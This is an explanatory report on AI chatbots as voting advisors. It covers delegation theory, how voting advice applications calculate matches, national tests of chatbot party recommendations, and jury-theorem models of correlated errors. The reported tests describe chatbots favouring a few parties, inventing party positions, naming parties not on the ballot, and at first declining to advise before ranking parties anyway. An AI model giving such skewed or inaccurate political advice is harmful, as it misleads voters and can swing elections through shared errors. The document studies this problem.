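- Agreement from other experts. This counts only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. If a guru's followers would repeat anything he said, their number adds nothing to his word.
- Judgments by people qualified to assess experts, which include degrees and professional accreditation.
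- Interests and biases that could distort an expert's opinion.
- Track records. A layperson can't evaluate an astronomer's calculations, but she can look up on the day to see whether the predicted eclipse happens.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns much the same list into questions for policymakers. It calls the skill needed to answer them social expertise, which means deciding whom to believe when one can't decide what to believe.

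Some of Goldman's tests work poorly on chatbots. A language model can produce a fluent case for either side of most political questions, so a persuasive argument from a chatbot is weak evidence that its conclusion is right. Agreement among several chatbots is also weaker evidence than agreement among several scholars, because developers train chatbots on overlapping text. Outside assessment works better, since an organisation such as Demos can put the same questions to several products and publish the errors, which no voter could do alone.

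Track records can test an advisor's forecasts but not its values, and examiners of an AI ruler would face the same limit. The whole list is also circular, because laypeople need some of the expertise they lack to recognise a relevant qualification or a good reply to an objection. The tests are probably more useful for ruling out bad advisors than for choosing among plausible ones.

### Liquid democracy

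In liquid democracy, every decision goes to a referendum, and each voter can either vote or pass her vote to someone else. That person can pass it on, along with any others he has received. The German Pirate Party adopted software for this, called LiquidFeedback, in 2010. Computer scientists and economists have since studied whether such delegation improves decisions. Most of their models assume that one of two options is correct and that everyone wants the correct one, so any harm from delegation in those models does not come from conflicting aims.

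*Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) places voters in a social network. Each votes correctly with some probability, and can delegate only to people she knows who are more competent than she is. In the simplest example, everyone knows the same expert, who is right with probability 4/5, while everyone else is right with probability 2/3. If everyone delegates to the expert, the group is right 80% of the time. If 101 people all vote instead, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. More generally, the mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that when voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right.

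Kahng and colleagues then asked whether any delegation rule could sometimes beat direct voting by a clear margin while its losses shrink to nothing as the electorate grows. They proved that no rule can do both if each voter decides by looking only at the people she knows. Any rule that sometimes helps must make voters delegate in some circumstances, and they constructed a network in which a great many voters are in those circumstances, all connected to the same few well-informed people. The chance that those few are all wrong does not shrink as the electorate grows, and when they are wrong the group is wrong too, although direct voting would almost certainly have succeeded. Capping the number of votes one person can receive solves the problem under mild assumptions, but the cap has to be enforced centrally.

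Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, use assumptions they consider more realistic. Any voter can delegate to any other, as she might to a well-known expert she has never met. Voters need only lean towards better-informed people, even if they can't identify them reliably. Under these conditions, votes spread out. In two of their three models, the largest number of votes that anyone collects grows only with the logarithm of the electorate, so a thousandfold increase in voters adds only a fixed amount. Large electorates then lose almost nothing by delegating, and sometimes gain.

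The result depends on voters delegating to many different people. If most of them chose one chatbot, the situation would resemble the simple example where everyone knows the same expert. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) makes a similar point about AI delegates, since a single failure in a model would affect every vote delegated to it.

Delegating to people with better judgment on average can also do harm if the same event can mislead them all. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study voters who delegate before a public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, that affects some people's judgment differently from others'. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whatever the report says. Specialists are right 95% of the time when the report is accurate and 45% when it is misleading. The two cases are equally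 likely, so the specialists average 70%. A large electorate that voted directly would almost always be right. If it delegated to a large group of specialists, it would usually be wrong when the report was misleading. Gilbert and colleagues prove that choosing delegates by average competence can cause this kind of failure. Their safest remedy is to delegate only to people who are better in every situation, which may leave few to choose from.

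Delegated votes also become concentrated on real platforms. A linguistics professor in the Pirate Party collected so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel*. Decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote on how to run shared funds or software, often allow delegation too. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites Hall and Miyazaki's study of 250,000 votes in 18 of these organisations, which found that some delegates amassed considerable power. Li and Pournaras attribute this partly to visibility, because people tend to delegate to those who already look popular. But concentrated power does not always lead to bad decisions. Kahng and colleagues mention a study of the Pirate Party's platform which found that the most powerful voters used their votes reasonably.

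### People delegate more than they should

A voter deciding whether to delegate has to consider what everyone else will do, and experiments suggest that people find this hard. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* that in any finite group with some experts and at least two others, some pattern of delegation makes the group slightly more likely to be right than if everyone voted. The proof assumes that some of the non-experts know almost nothing. In the best pattern, few people delegate.

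In one of their laboratory settings, four ordinary members and one expert must work out which of two boxes contains a prize. Each receives a hint and learns how reliable it is. The expert's hint is right 70% of the time, and the others' reliability varies between 50% and 70%. If everyone votes, the group is right 71.7% of the time. If only members whose hints are less than about 54% reliable delegate to the expert, it is right 73.1% of the time. If everyone delegates, it is right 70% of the time, because the expert decides alone. A member with a 55% hint should therefore vote, even though she knows the expert is better informed. If she were deciding alone, as in the worked example above, she should follow the expert.

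Across 20 sessions with 300 people, ordinary members delegated between two and three and a half times as often as the best pattern required. Even in groups of five with hints that were at least 65% accurate, they delegated more than 37% of the time. Delegation and majority voting usually produced the same decision, and the difference in raw accuracy was not statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues then resampled their data 100,000 times and compared the two methods only where they disagreed. Majority voting did better in 70% of these simulated experiments for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen.

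In their other experiment, people had no numbers to compare. Online, 550 participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. They could then vote on the group's answer or, depending on the treatment, delegate or abstain. The experts were those who had recently done best. Groups that could delegate did worse than majority voting at every size, from 5 to 125 people, and in the same kind of simulation majority voting won between 87% and 97% of the time. Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they thought experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%.

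Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves only with the expert, forgetting that others are delegating too, and that they underestimate how much information is lost when fewer of them vote. Groups whose members could abstain instead of delegating performed about as well as majority voting, and often slightly better in the first experiment, because abstaining leaves the decision to everyone who still votes. A voter who knows nothing about a contest for county assessor may therefore do better to leave it blank than to copy a recommendation that thousands of others are copying.

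Mooers and colleagues calculated that when a group has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four members who are right between 50% and 70% of the time, the best use of delegation raises the group's chance of being right by 14%. Experiments have measured smaller gains. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues let groups of people who knew one another delegate their answers to general-knowledge questions. Votes tended to move towards more competent members, but the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly than they did by majority vote. A chatbot may have a larger advantage over its users than the experts in these studies had over their groups.

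### Chatbots, parties, unions and friends

Long before chatbots, citizens relied on the political judgment of parties, unions and friends, who differ in how well they meet the conditions for useful delegation. A chatbot's strongest qualification is its knowledge. It can offer some information on every contest on a ballot, including minor local offices that a party leaflet may ignore, although its accuracy varies. A party knows a great deal about legislation but selects the facts that help it. A union knows its own industry and employment law far better than foreign policy. A friend may know little more than the voter, unless she follows local politics as closely as the friends David Rand consulted about his school board.

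Voters can judge how far parties, unions and friends share their aims more confidently than they can judge this for a chatbot. A party publishes its programme, so a voter can see roughly how far she agrees with it, though the party also wants office for its own sake. A union's members can expect it to share their interest in higher pay, and can ignore its views on abortion if they like. Years of acquaintance reveal a friend's values. The company that makes a chatbot may train it to avoid taking sides, but a voter still doesn't know how its answers weigh one issue against another. The company also has interests of its own, for instance in how governments regulate AI. The mirroring that Rand warned about makes it even harder to judge how far a chatbot shares a voter's aims.

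How advice gets checked depends on who gives it. Rival parties and journalists attack a party's claims in public, so a voter benefits even if she checks nothing herself. A union's endorsement is public too. A friend's advice is private, but the voter can ask how the friend knows. A chatbot's advice is also private, so opponents can't reply to it, but the user can ask for sources and open them, as Rikki Powers did with some of his links, or put the question to a competing chatbot.

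Voters have less power over a chatbot that gives bad advice than over a party, a union or a friend. They can vote a party out of office, and union members can elect new leaders or leave. A friend who gives careless advice risks the friendship. A user can switch to another chatbot, but only after she realises the advice was bad, which may take years or never happen. Most people use chatbots mainly for other things, so a company probably loses few customers over one poor recommendation for county judge. In Lupia's terms, the penalty for misleading a voter is small, so she has to rely more on verification or on shared aims that she can't easily confirm.

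## How AI advisors match voters to parties, and how well they do it

An advisor can share a voter's aims and still recommend the wrong party if it misjudges which party is closest to her. Voting advice applications match voters to parties using published rules, and researchers now use similar rules to grade chatbots.

### How a voting advice application finds a match

The makers of an application begin by choosing questions. StemWijzer and Kieskompas each have 30, according to *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education runs, has 38. Switzerland's Smartvote had 75 questions in 14 policy areas for the 2023 National Council election, including whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, according to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*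 (2026).

Next, the makers record where each party stands. In Wahl-O-Mat, parties respond to the same statements as voters and can agree, disagree or stay neutral. *Polistemics* (2026), which uses Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer data to test language models, describes these positions as the joint work of citizens, parties and researchers. Each position comes with a written explanation. Smartvote asks individual candidates to choose between yes, rather yes, rather no and no, and converts their answers to 100, 75, 25 and 0. Academics without such answers often use the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on numerical scales.

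The user then gives her own answers and, in many applications, marks the issues that matter most to her. The application uses a distance rule to score each party by comparing its answers with hers, then ranks the parties by score. According to *MÖVE* (2026), Wahl-O-Mat shows a percentage match for every party.

Political scientists usually write the distance rule as a weighted sum. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use this version:

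congruence with party j = − Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on it, wᵢ is how much the issue matters to her, and the sum runs over all issues. Complete agreement gives a score of zero. Disagreement lowers the score, fastest on the issues with the largest weights.

Suppose a voter compares two parties on three issues:

| Issue | Weight | Party A differs by | Party B differs by | A, weighted | B, weighted |
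|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Immigration | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Climate | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Without weights, party B is closer to the voter, 2 points away against party A's 3. With weights, party A is the better match, with a congruence of −5 against B's −10, because B's only disagreement with the voter is on climate, the issue she cares about most. No manifesto contains those weights, so the voter has to supply them. An application that does not ask for them in effect weights every issue equally.

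### Small design choices can change the winner

The rule for measuring distance, like the weights, can decide the result. Suppose party C is 2 points from the voter on each of three issues, while party D agrees with her on two and is 5 points away on the third. If the application adds up the differences, D is closer, at 5 against 6. If it squares each difference before adding, which penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones, C is closer, at 12 against 25. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much one serious disagreement should count against a party.

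The choice of questions matters as much. Suppose parties A and B are compared without weights, and a fourth question is added on which A agrees with the voter and B is 2 points away. Their total distances from the voter become 3 and 4, so A replaces B as the closer match. The makers can cause such a change without intending to. If they ask two questions about climate and one about taxes, climate counts double for everyone. The type of question matters too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that language models look progressive when they answer Smartvote's general questions and centrist when they decide on actual Swiss referendums.

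Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, conclude that small choices about questions, distance measure and weights can change recommendations substantially. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) examines how someone could exploit this sensitivity in Smartvote to shift its matches. But the makers of an application publish these choices, so a critic can repeat the calculation with other settings and show what changes.

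### What a chatbot does differently

Chatbot users can raise issues in their own words, such as a hospital closing in their town. This can be an improvement on voting advice applications, whose makers choose the issues and questions beforehand. Users can also ask a chatbot what a policy means. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who do not understand 10 of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements end up clicking at random on those. Chatbots may also reach people whom the applications miss. Atkinson and Saproza point out that the heaviest users of these applications are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, and so probably need the least help.

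A chatbot's knowledge of party positions is less dependable, because the parties usually haven't checked the text it comes from. Atkinson and Saproza cite Batzner and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial models struggled to reproduce German parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. Scores on such tests can be misleading. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) tests models on 4,788 positions from 64 German parties, and 47.5% of those positions are "agree", so a model that knew nothing about the parties could get almost half of them right by always answering "agree".

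According to *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), language models can rank parties on an issue even when they cannot place them on a scale. Matching a voter to the nearest party requires those placements. For example, a voter might be at 7 on an 11-point immigration scale, where higher numbers mean stricter rules. If the moderate party is at 5 and the strict party at 8, the strict party is nearer to her. If they are at 6 and 11, the moderate party is nearer. A model that knows only which party is stricter cannot tell these cases apart.

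Searching the web does not necessarily solve the problem, because the evidence a voter's search finds about a party may be missing, vague, in conflict with another passage or buried among irrelevant text. *Polistemics* tests how well models perform under each of these conditions.

The weights and the distance rule are the hardest parts of a chatbot's matching to see. Atkinson and Saproza observe that language models tend to reason about voting in terms of preferences and priorities, much as a voting advice application does. But the reasons a chatbot gives are also generated text, and they may not describe how it chose the party. A user who asks it to weight climate differently cannot be sure that only the weight has changed.

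Some developers keep the conversational format but control which sources the chatbot uses. Before the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched wahl.chat, which answers questions about parties from their manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto does not address the question. This approach improves the chatbot's knowledge of party positions more than how well it matches voters to parties. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the system is still probabilistic and that a determined user can nudge it towards a biased answer.

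### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza, two political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, tested whether an ordinary language model could do the job of a voting advice application. They used the German Longitudinal Election Study, a survey conducted after the 2025 federal election, and kept the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted. Respondents had given their positions, from 1 to 11, on taxes and social services, immigration, and the trade-off between climate protection and economic growth, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5.

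The researchers uploaded these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people, along with the wording of the survey questions, but withheld age, education, social class and party loyalty. They asked it to name the one party each person should support with the party vote, which Germans cast separately from their vote for a local candidate. They then scored each recommended party with the formula above, using the positions of seven parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey. They compared this score with the scores of the party the person had actually chosen and the party the formula ranked first, which serves as the expert benchmark.

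Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to them on the three issues. Just over a third had already voted for the party it recommended, and just over 12% would have ended up further away. The average gain was 7.84 points on the congruence score, roughly what a voter would gain from a party 1.5 points closer to her on an issue she rates as very important.

Voters with the least interest in politics were predicted to gain 43% more from an advisor than those with the most, and voters with the least formal education 32% more than those with the most, after controlling for the party each person voted for. Older voters were also predicted to gain more, while gender and social class made no significant difference. Well-informed people probably stood to gain less because they had already found a party close to their views.

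Gemini recommended the same party as the expert benchmark for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% under the benchmark, and just under 15% of the sample had voted for the party. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the benchmark, and hardly ever recommended the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), which does not fit neatly on the left or the right.

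Most mismatches were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the benchmark had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP, and most of those it had matched with Die Linke were recommended the Social Democrats (SPD) instead. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the benchmark matched with the SPD but Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU.

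Atkinson and Saproza cannot trace the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Journalists and scholars have written a great deal about the AfD, so the party may be more prominent in Gemini's training text than Die Linke or the BSW. Gemini may also place the parties differently than the experts do. If it rates the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration, voters who want strict immigration policy will end up closer to the AfD.

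Gemini may instead use a directional rule, which favours a party firmly on the voter's side over one that is merely close. Some political scientists think voters choose parties this way. The rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's. On the 11-point scale, whose midpoint is 6, a party at 8 scores 2 × 2 = 4 for a voter at 8, while a party at 11 scores 2 × 5 = 10. This would favour parties at the edges, but it would not explain why Die Linke did so badly.

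The researchers ran all 6,022 cases again to check whether chance explained the results. The parties' overall shares were practically identical, so the lean towards the AfD is systematic. For 15% of the voters, however, Gemini named a different party the second time. That hardly matters for a study of the electorate, but it means a voter could have got different advice by asking again, which would not happen with a published rule.

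The finding that half of voters would gain should be treated with considerable caution. The study scores the advice on the same three issues that Gemini received, but voters may have had others in mind. Someone who chose Die Linke because of rents, or the BSW because of the war in Ukraine, appears in the data as poorly matched. This probably helps explain the odd result that voters of these two parties showed the largest gains from advice that almost never named their party. Atkinson and Saproza say that dozens of other considerations could serve a voter's interests and that the test is only a first check.

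Congruence also leaves out whether a party is competent, honest or likely to win seats. The benchmark relies on experts' impressions from 2024, so it would count Gemini as wrong wherever Gemini had better information about the 2025 campaign. The researchers tested one model in one country, and they gave it political views as neat numbers instead of through a conversation. Real users describe their views loosely, and a chatbot that remembers earlier chats may let those chats influence its answer.

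### Tests in the Netherlands, Hungary, Denmark and Wales

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had reached a much harsher verdict a year earlier. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their recommendations with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Its press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came out on top in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was above 80%.

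Every party had the same number of profiles, and the authority's results mention eleven parties, so an accurate advisor should have ranked those two first in less than about a fifth of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended the Farmer-Citizen Movement (BBB), the Christian Democrats (CDA), the SGP or DENK, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left and one on the right "sucked up all the votes" in their corner. He thought a language model was likely to pick the party that seemed a safe choice for someone on that side, and to miss the differences between parties that agree on most issues.

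The authority repeated the exercise for the 2026 municipal elections with five chatbots, this time including Claude. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, by the email and cloud-storage company Beeble, reports that fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large part of the municipal vote. The chatbots also invented party positions or stated the opposite of what a party wanted. A Dutch minister told parliament, in an answer published in the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen (official publications), that AI voting aids made mistakes, named parties that were not standing and remained unreliable even under strict instructions.

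The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, during Hungary's election campaign. To make the task as easy as possible, its researchers took each party's exact positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, and presented them to the chatbots as a voter's own views. For each of five parties, they asked each chatbot ten times whom to vote for and ten times for a percentage match with every party, for a total of 200 answers.

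In Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), when asked whom to vote for, Gemini identified the governing party, Fidesz, in all ten attempts with the Fidesz profile, but identified the main opposition party, Tisza, in only one of ten attempts with the Tisza profile. ChatGPT identified Fidesz in half of the Fidesz attempts and Tisza in none of the Tisza attempts. In half of the Tisza attempts, it said the closest match was the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small party with no significant chance of passing the 5% threshold for seats. A voter who followed that advice would probably have wasted her vote, but congruence scores don't measure whether a vote is wasted.

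The percentage matches were no better. ChatGPT gave scores to several parties that were not standing but never to Tisza. Given the same Fidesz profile, it put the match with the party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* summarises the full study of July 2026, which confirmed that both systems often missed the right party. By then Tisza had won a two-thirds majority. Each result rests on only ten attempts, so the exact percentages are rough, but ten failures out of ten with a perfect profile are unlikely to be due to chance. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so much of the text that models learn from predates its rise.

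A Danish team found uneven matching with a different kind of voter. The University of Copenhagen's news article *Researchers* describes how Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues built fictitious voters in February and March 2026 from real candidates' answers to a candidate test. They asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to recommend parties using only what the models had learned in training. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

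The team also had the models answer political statements themselves. Their answers placed them all at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Yet the parties they over-recommended included Liberal Alliance, a free-market party of the right. A chatbot's own political leaning is therefore a poor guide to the party it will recommend. The German result fits this, since a leftward lean would not explain the extra recommendations for the AfD.

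Before the Welsh Senedd election of May 2026, BBC journalists posed as fictional voters. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok whom to vote for, who was standing in their area and how the voting system worked. Several of the chatbots gave inaccurate and confusing replies. Some at first refused to say whom to vote for, but later did. A test like this can show the kinds of replies voters may get, but not how often they get them.

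In the other tests, too, refusals did little to stop chatbots from guiding voters. Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini often declined to advise and then ranked the parties. On the eve of the US midterm elections, Katie McQue of NPR, the American public radio network, reported that four of the five chatbots she tried gave her a list of candidates to vote for when pushed (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

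### Why the verdicts differ

The German results seem encouraging and the Dutch and Hungarian results seem damning, but much of the difference comes from which voters the researchers used. Atkinson and Saproza used a real electorate, in which most people match one of a few large parties. The Dutch authority and Liberties gave every party equal weight, which exposes any weakness in matching voters to small or new parties.

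Suppose a chatbot finds the right party for 80% of voters who belong with one of three well-known parties, but for only 5% of those who belong with one of seven obscure ones. If 85% of the electorate belongs with the well-known parties, the chatbot is right for about 69% of voters. In a test with equal numbers of profiles for all ten parties, it would be right only 27.5% of the time. The 69% figure describes the average voter's experience, but the 27.5% figure better reflects the risk to supporters of small parties.

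The studies also set different standards. In the German study, the advice only had to beat the party a person had chosen to count as a gain, and people often chose their party because of issues the study did not measure. In the Hungarian study, the chatbot had to identify one exact party from a complete list of its positions. Gemini's agreement with the expert benchmark, just under 70%, is the fairer figure to compare with the other tests. It means that almost a third of voters got a worse match than a simple formula would have given them.

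The form of the question probably helped Gemini too. It received three numerical positions with their weights, the wording of each scale, and an instruction to name one party. The Hungarian chatbots received a list of opinions, with no indication of which mattered most, and an open request for advice. Models have also improved since the Dutch test of 2025, but these studies cannot be used to measure by how much because each used a different task.

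In the tests that can be compared, chatbots usually find the correct side of politics, left or right, but then favour one or two parties on it. Media attention would explain why they favour the PVV and the AfD and neglect Die Linke, but it wouldn't account for how often the Dutch chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little press coverage. An advisor may therefore favour parties that nobody could predict from their size, their fame or the model's own opinions, and testing is the only way to find them.

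### Errors about the election itself

A match is useless if the party or candidate is not on the ballot. Chatbots have become more accurate on election facts like this. In early 2024, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five leading models on election questions and found half of the answers inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. *AI and Elections*, by the American nonprofit States United, found errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. The nonprofit tested both again in January and February 2026 and found no errors in 402 answers about three states.

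Accurate answers can still be incomplete. In the same tests, ChatGPT left out some declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Most of these omissions were in answers about Arizona, where at least nine people were running and more could still file. A voter who asks which candidate fits her best will not hear about any the chatbot leaves out.

Chatbots do even worse on local questions. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not state the congressional district, and 22% of the rest gave the wrong one. Overall, only about four guides in ten named the right district, and about one in nine named the wrong one. ChatGPT also listed a Senate election in Missouri that did not exist.

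The reporters traced some errors to websites that appeared to be AI-generated. One of ChatGPT's sources for a Georgia address was a test site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". The site put the county in the wrong district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake.

Two other studies found errors in about a third of answers. In the Demos test in Scotland, researchers asked each service 75 questions about three constituencies on one day in March 2026, and 34.1% of the answers contained a mistake (Robinson, *The New Election Threat*). Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

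Long answers look worse when a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, about 34% of answers with eight independent claims will contain a mistake. A chatbot can therefore have a third of its answers marked wrong while being right about most individual facts, though a voter has no way to know which claim is wrong.

The errors also vary in seriousness. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports on a test of seven AI products that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned in October 2026. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% could have misled someone into a mistake such as missing a deadline or skipping a required step. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

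Voters cannot easily avoid errors by choosing the best product, because the rankings change from test to test. ChatGPT made errors in 46.2% of its answers about Scotland, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 9% for Grok. The companion chatbot Replika did worst in that test, with errors in 56.4% of answers. But in the American test, ChatGPT was wrong on one voting question in ten, while Copilot was wrong on one in four and Claude on one in three.

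OpenAI announced on 20 October in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works, an organisation that works with American election officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and voting locations. Anthropic has a similar partnership. Such data should reduce errors about when and where to vote, but it contains no party positions, so it cannot help a chatbot match voters to parties.

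## What happens to an election when many voters follow the same advisor

A chatbot that wrongly favours one party repeats the mistake to everyone who asks a similar question. When many voters make the same mistake because they rely on the same source, their errors are correlated. Correlated errors can change an election result more easily than scattered ones, which tend to cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

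Condorcet's 1785 result about independent voters, now called the jury theorem, makes three assumptions:

- Voters choose between two options by majority, and one option is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p, which is greater than 0.5.
- Voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. All three are right with probability 8/27. Exactly two are right with probability 12/27, because this can happen in three ways, each with probability 4/27. The majority is therefore right 20/27 of the time, or 74%, compared with 67% for each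 voter alone.

When each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority much more likely to be right. Estlund calculates that if 10,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

### One advisor for everyone

If 1,001 voters would each be right 55% of the time when judging independently, their majority would be right 99.9% of the time. If they all copy an advisor who is right 80% of the time, each voter is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. The same happens when everyone in a liquid democracy delegates to the same expert.

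The same thing can happen when only a small share of voters follow the advisor. Let r be that share, and suppose the advisor is wrong. All the followers vote for the wrong option. Of the remaining 1 − r, a fraction p vote for the right one, so in a large electorate it receives about (1 − r)p of all votes. It wins only if

(1 − r)p > 1/2, which means r < 1 − 1/(2p).

At p = 0.55 the limit is about 9%. If the share of followers is above it, the advisor's mistakes decide the result. With a million voters and an advisor who is right 80% of the time, the change is abrupt:

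| Voters who follow the advisor | Average chance that a voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | almost 100% |
| 8% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, show that a slightly more accurate opinion leader can make an electorate much less likely to choose correctly. They assume that voters know how accurate the leader is and follow him only if he is more accurate than they are. If voters are right 55% of the time, they ignore a leader who is right 54% of the time, and a large electorate almost always chooses correctly. If the leader is right 56% of the time, they all follow him, and the electorate is right only 56% of the time. The result is similar when voters follow leaders less mechanically, as long as better leaders attract more followers. Between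 two leaders who both have enough followers to decide the election, the more accurate one is better.

The 9% limit depends on how well voters would do unaided. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt et al., 2024) extends the theorem to any number of options and to voters of unequal ability. Let Δ be the margin by which voters on average favour the right option over its strongest rival. The electorate is safe from a wrong leader if the share of followers stays below Δ/(1 + Δ). This limit is again 9% for a 10-point margin, but less than 4% for a 4-point margin and almost 29% for a 40-point margin. A shared advisor is therefore most dangerous when the electorate would be almost evenly divided without the advisor.

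In Scotland in 2026, 7% of voters used a chatbot to help decide their vote, which seems close to these limits. But these voters used several different chatbots, and many probably didn't copy the answer they got.

### When unaided voters do worse than a coin toss

When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 48% of the time, their majority is right only about 10% of the time. If enough of them copy an advisor who is right 80% of the time, the majority's chance of being right rises to about 80%. Few voters need to copy it. If a fraction r of them do, then when the advisor is right, the right option receives on average r + 0.48(1 − r) of the votes, which exceeds half once r is above about 4%.

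A shared advisor can therefore help or harm depending on whether voters are right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Brennan claims that voters' economic mistakes lean in one direction, which means that p is below 0.5 on some questions. If he is right, citizens would do better to follow a good advisor on those questions and ignore it on the rest. But they would have to know which questions those are, and people seldom recognise their own systematic mistakes.

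### If voters want different things

The theorem assumes that one option is correct for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and that the standard of correctness depends on which they are judging. Some critics doubt that any facts make a political choice correct.

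Correlated errors still matter if each voter only wants the party closest to her own views. Suppose party A suits 55% of voters and party B suits 45%, and everyone follows an advisor that names the wrong party for 20% of people on each side. A receives 53% of the vote (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2) and still wins. If the advisor instead makes errors only for A's natural supporters, sending 20% of them to B, A receives 44% and loses, although the advisor has misled only 11% of voters instead of 20%. The direction of an advisor's errors can therefore matter more than their number. Gemini made this kind of directional error in the German test, where it recommended the AfD too often.

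### Voters were never independent

The main reply to these calculations is that the 1,001 voters were never independent. The philosopher John Rawls thought it clear that votes are not independent, because people influence one another through discussion. A secret ballot does not make them independent either. According to the encyclopedia, voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which make them right or wrong together even if they never speak to each other.

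Several theorists have asked how far Condorcet's result holds when votes are correlated. Krishna Ladha showed in the 1990s that majorities can still do well if the average correlation is low enough, and that they do better the more independent the voters are. Estlund argues that votes can remain statistically independent even when voters defer to an opinion leader. In his example, two voters who are each right 55% of the time defer somewhat to a leader who is right 80% of the time, and their accuracy rises to 60%. The probability that one is right, given that the other is right, is also 60%, so their votes are still independent. Estlund assumes that the leader does not vote, which is unrealistic for politicians but true of a chatbot.

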